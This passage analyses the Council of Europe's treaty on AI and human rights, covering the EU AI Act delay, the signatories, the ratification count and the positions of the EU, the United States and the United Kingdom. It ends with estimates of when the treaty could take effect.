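The delay does not change the treaty's requirements, but it could temporarily leave the EU with less evidence that it meets them. If the treaty takes effect for the EU before December 2027, the rules that correspond most closely to Article 16 will not yet apply to the vendor or the city in the welfare example. To show compliance, the EU would have to cite data protection and anti-discrimination law, which partly overlap with those rules. It might never have to defend this gap in detail, because its first report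 to the Conference of the Parties is due within two years of its becoming a Party, and the high-risk rules could apply by then.

The exemption for older systems may be harder to justify. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, unless the design changes significantly. The welfare system could therefore be sold to one city in 2027 and ten more in 2028 without meeting those rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The treaty has no exemption for older systems, and its Article 16 calls for risk management throughout a system's life, so the EU would need to show that its other laws protect claimants in the meantime.

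## Who has signed and ratified, and when could the treaty take effect?

The treaty does not yet bind anyone because too few governments have ratified it. By the start of December 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified. The treaty needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states outside the EU. Even if all three arrived before the end of December, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

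Marcu's cheat sheet came out three months before the treaty opened for signature, so it could not name any signatories.

### Twenty-one signatories

Nine states and the EU signed the treaty at the opening ceremony in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, wrote on X, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". This was an exaggeration, because countries that join the treaty don't take on the Act's detailed rules for companies. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, but the first came 20 months after the ceremony.

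Eleven more states have signed since the ceremony. The Dutch government's register of the Council of Europe treaty gives these dates:

| Date of signature | Council of Europe member states | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
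| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

Support is strongest among the nineteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to draft the treaty, but only five of them have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Uruguay is the only signatory in Latin America. No African state can sign yet because none took part in the drafting.

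### The count so far

The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), its treaty office's monthly list. The November list, as of the 26th, showed no further change to the AI treaty.

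The EU's ratification counts only towards the five required, while Bosnia's also counts towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. Two of the three ratifications still needed must therefore come from member states, but the other could come from any signatory, including Japan or the United States.

As of August 2025, the United Kingdom and Norway had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France had not signed it. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a news article for the auditing firm BABL AI, incorrectly states in an update from that month that these three countries and others had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025.

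### Why EU countries cannot make up the numbers

The EU joins this treaty on behalf of all its member states, so France is not on the list of signatories. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its procedure file. The member states' ministers approved the treaty on 21 April. The EU then ratified it in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

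In its April decision, the Council of the European Union explains that the treaty covers much of the same ground as the AI Act and other EU laws, so joining it could affect those laws or alter their scope. Under the EU's founding treaties, this means only the EU itself can conclude it. The 27 EU countries make up more than half of the Council of Europe's membership, but together they supply only one of the five ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, and that one doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states.

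The decision leaves one way for the member states to join later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose allowing the member states to join alongside the EU. This will not help the treaty reach five ratifications, because the Parties will settle the voting rules only after the treaty has taken effect.

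The other Parties may well resist the EU's request for 27 votes. If all 21 signatories ratified, the EU would have 27 of the 47 votes and could win any question that the rules left to a simple majority. With only five Parties, the EU would have 27 votes and the other four would have one each. The EU can reply that its countries would have had 27 votes anyway if they had joined separately. But the Parties must agree on the rules by consensus, so a single small state could block the request.

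The decision also bars the Commission from discussing national security in the Conference, because the member states are responsible for that subject. These states will not be Parties, although each may send a representative with the EU's delegation. If other Parties asked whether French or Polish security agencies respect international law when they use AI, the EU's delegation would have no position to give.

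### The United States

The Biden administration signed the treaty four months before leaving office. Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, or 67 votes if all attend. Presidents also conclude some international agreements without the Senate, but joining the treaty that way would still require the president's support.

President Trump has shown little interest in ratifying the treaty. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Existing American law might meet many of the treaty's loosely worded duties, but joining would also mean answering other governments' questions about American AI policy, which would be hard to reconcile with the president's position. American ratification before his term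 ends in January 2029 looks very unlikely.

In October 2026, the Dutch register still listed the American signature, so a later president could send the treaty to the Senate without signing it again.

The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. Ratification by the United States would count towards that total but is not required. Its absence would matter more for the treaty's reach, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

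### The United Kingdom

British ratification would count towards both totals, and the government has repeatedly endorsed the treaty. When the United Kingdom signed, the Ministry of Justice promised that existing laws and measures "will be enhanced" once the treaty took effect there, the Law Gazette reported. As an example, the ministry said parts of the Online Safety Act would deal better with AI systems that use biased data.

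The British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can vote to delay ratification. The government also tries to bring domestic law into line first. In the UK Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026), a minister said of a different treaty, on compensation for Ukraine, that the government would lay the text before Parliament and that "further domestic steps" would follow.

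Parliamentarians asked about ratifying the AI treaty at least three times in 2026, and no minister gave a date. On 3 February, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy, asked when the government would ratify the treaty and how it would implement it. Lord Leong replied for the government with a general statement about international cooperation, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

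Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave the most informative answer three weeks later, in evidence that appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" but described the work needed as "pretty extensive", given the treaty's broad scope. Asked how the government would meet the treaty's obligations on the private sector, Narayan said it was still working out how to fit the treaty to Britain's system of separate regulators for separate sectors. Whether this would mean extending the rules for private companies was "still an open question".

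At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti pointed to a possible gap in the Human Rights Act, which applies only to public authorities and so gives people little direct protection when a private company uses AI. Narayan replied that equality law covers private employers. That would help someone whom a hiring tool had marked down because of a disability, but it might not help with the treaty's other requirements, such as giving people enough information to contest a decision.

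Lord Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that the treaty "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", and that it allows regulation sector by sector. This is a fair reading, but it makes the delay harder to explain. If the treaty fits the British approach, the government could declare that it will take "other appropriate measures" on private companies and ratify fairly soon. Ministers have probably not decided how much new law they want.

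Signatories may now wait longer for the Council of Europe treaty to take effect. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", a separate international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would not help bring the treaty into force, but it could reach further, because the G20 includes China, India and Brazil, none of which can currently sign the treaty.

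Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Ratification would also be delayed if the government had planned to implement the treaty through that bill. If the government wants binding international rules, it could get some much sooner by ratifying the treaty it has already signed.

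### Who could ratify next?

Switzerland has the clearest plan. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and write it into Swiss law. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* page gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for putting a draft law out to consultation, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM, now gives spring 2027. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and guidelines and voluntary industry codes will cover the rest. Because parliament must then approve ratification, as Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence* explains, Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

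Bosnia moved much faster. Its government approved plans in June 2025 to sign the treaty and then begin ratification, according to *Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025). Bosnia signed that December and ratified less than eleven months later, on the same day it ratified two other Council of Europe treaties, one on trafficking in human organs and one on the profession of lawyer. This shows that a government can ratify within a year of signing, though it is little evidence of how well Bosnia will apply the AI treaty.

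Other candidates for EU membership may follow. Albania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine must bring their laws into line with EU law, including the AI Act, before they can join. They could then use the same laws to carry out the treaty, as the EU plans to do, so ratifying would take little extra work. Ukraine has already declared how it will deal with private companies, so it has one less decision to make.

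Norway has also made its declaration on private companies. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area, through which they adopt most of the EU's single market law, so all three could end up relying on the AI Act's rules as well. However, Norway and Iceland signed on the first day and had still not ratified 27 months later, which weakens this argument.

These governments can act faster when they choose to. Norway signed the convention on a claims commission for Ukraine in December 2025 and ratified it in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's treaty list. Ukraine took five months, and at least eight signatories had ratified that convention by early October 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since the claims commission responds to a war and does not require governments to review their rules for a whole technology. Still, it suggests that the AI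 treaty is not a priority for many signatories.

The treaty needs three more ratifications. Japan, Canada, Israel or Uruguay could supply one of them, but the four countries together could not supply all three. If all four ratified, the treaty would have six ratifications and still could not take effect, because Bosnia would be the only Council of Europe member state to have ratified it.

If the most recent signatories, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, each take as long as Bosnia did to ratify after signing, Armenia would ratify in mid-December 2026, North Macedonia in late March 2027 and Albania in early May. Albania's ratification would be the fifth, and the treaty would take effect on 1 September 2027. This estimate is probably optimistic, because none of the seven member states that signed on the first day has ratified yet. A date in 2028 is at least as likely.
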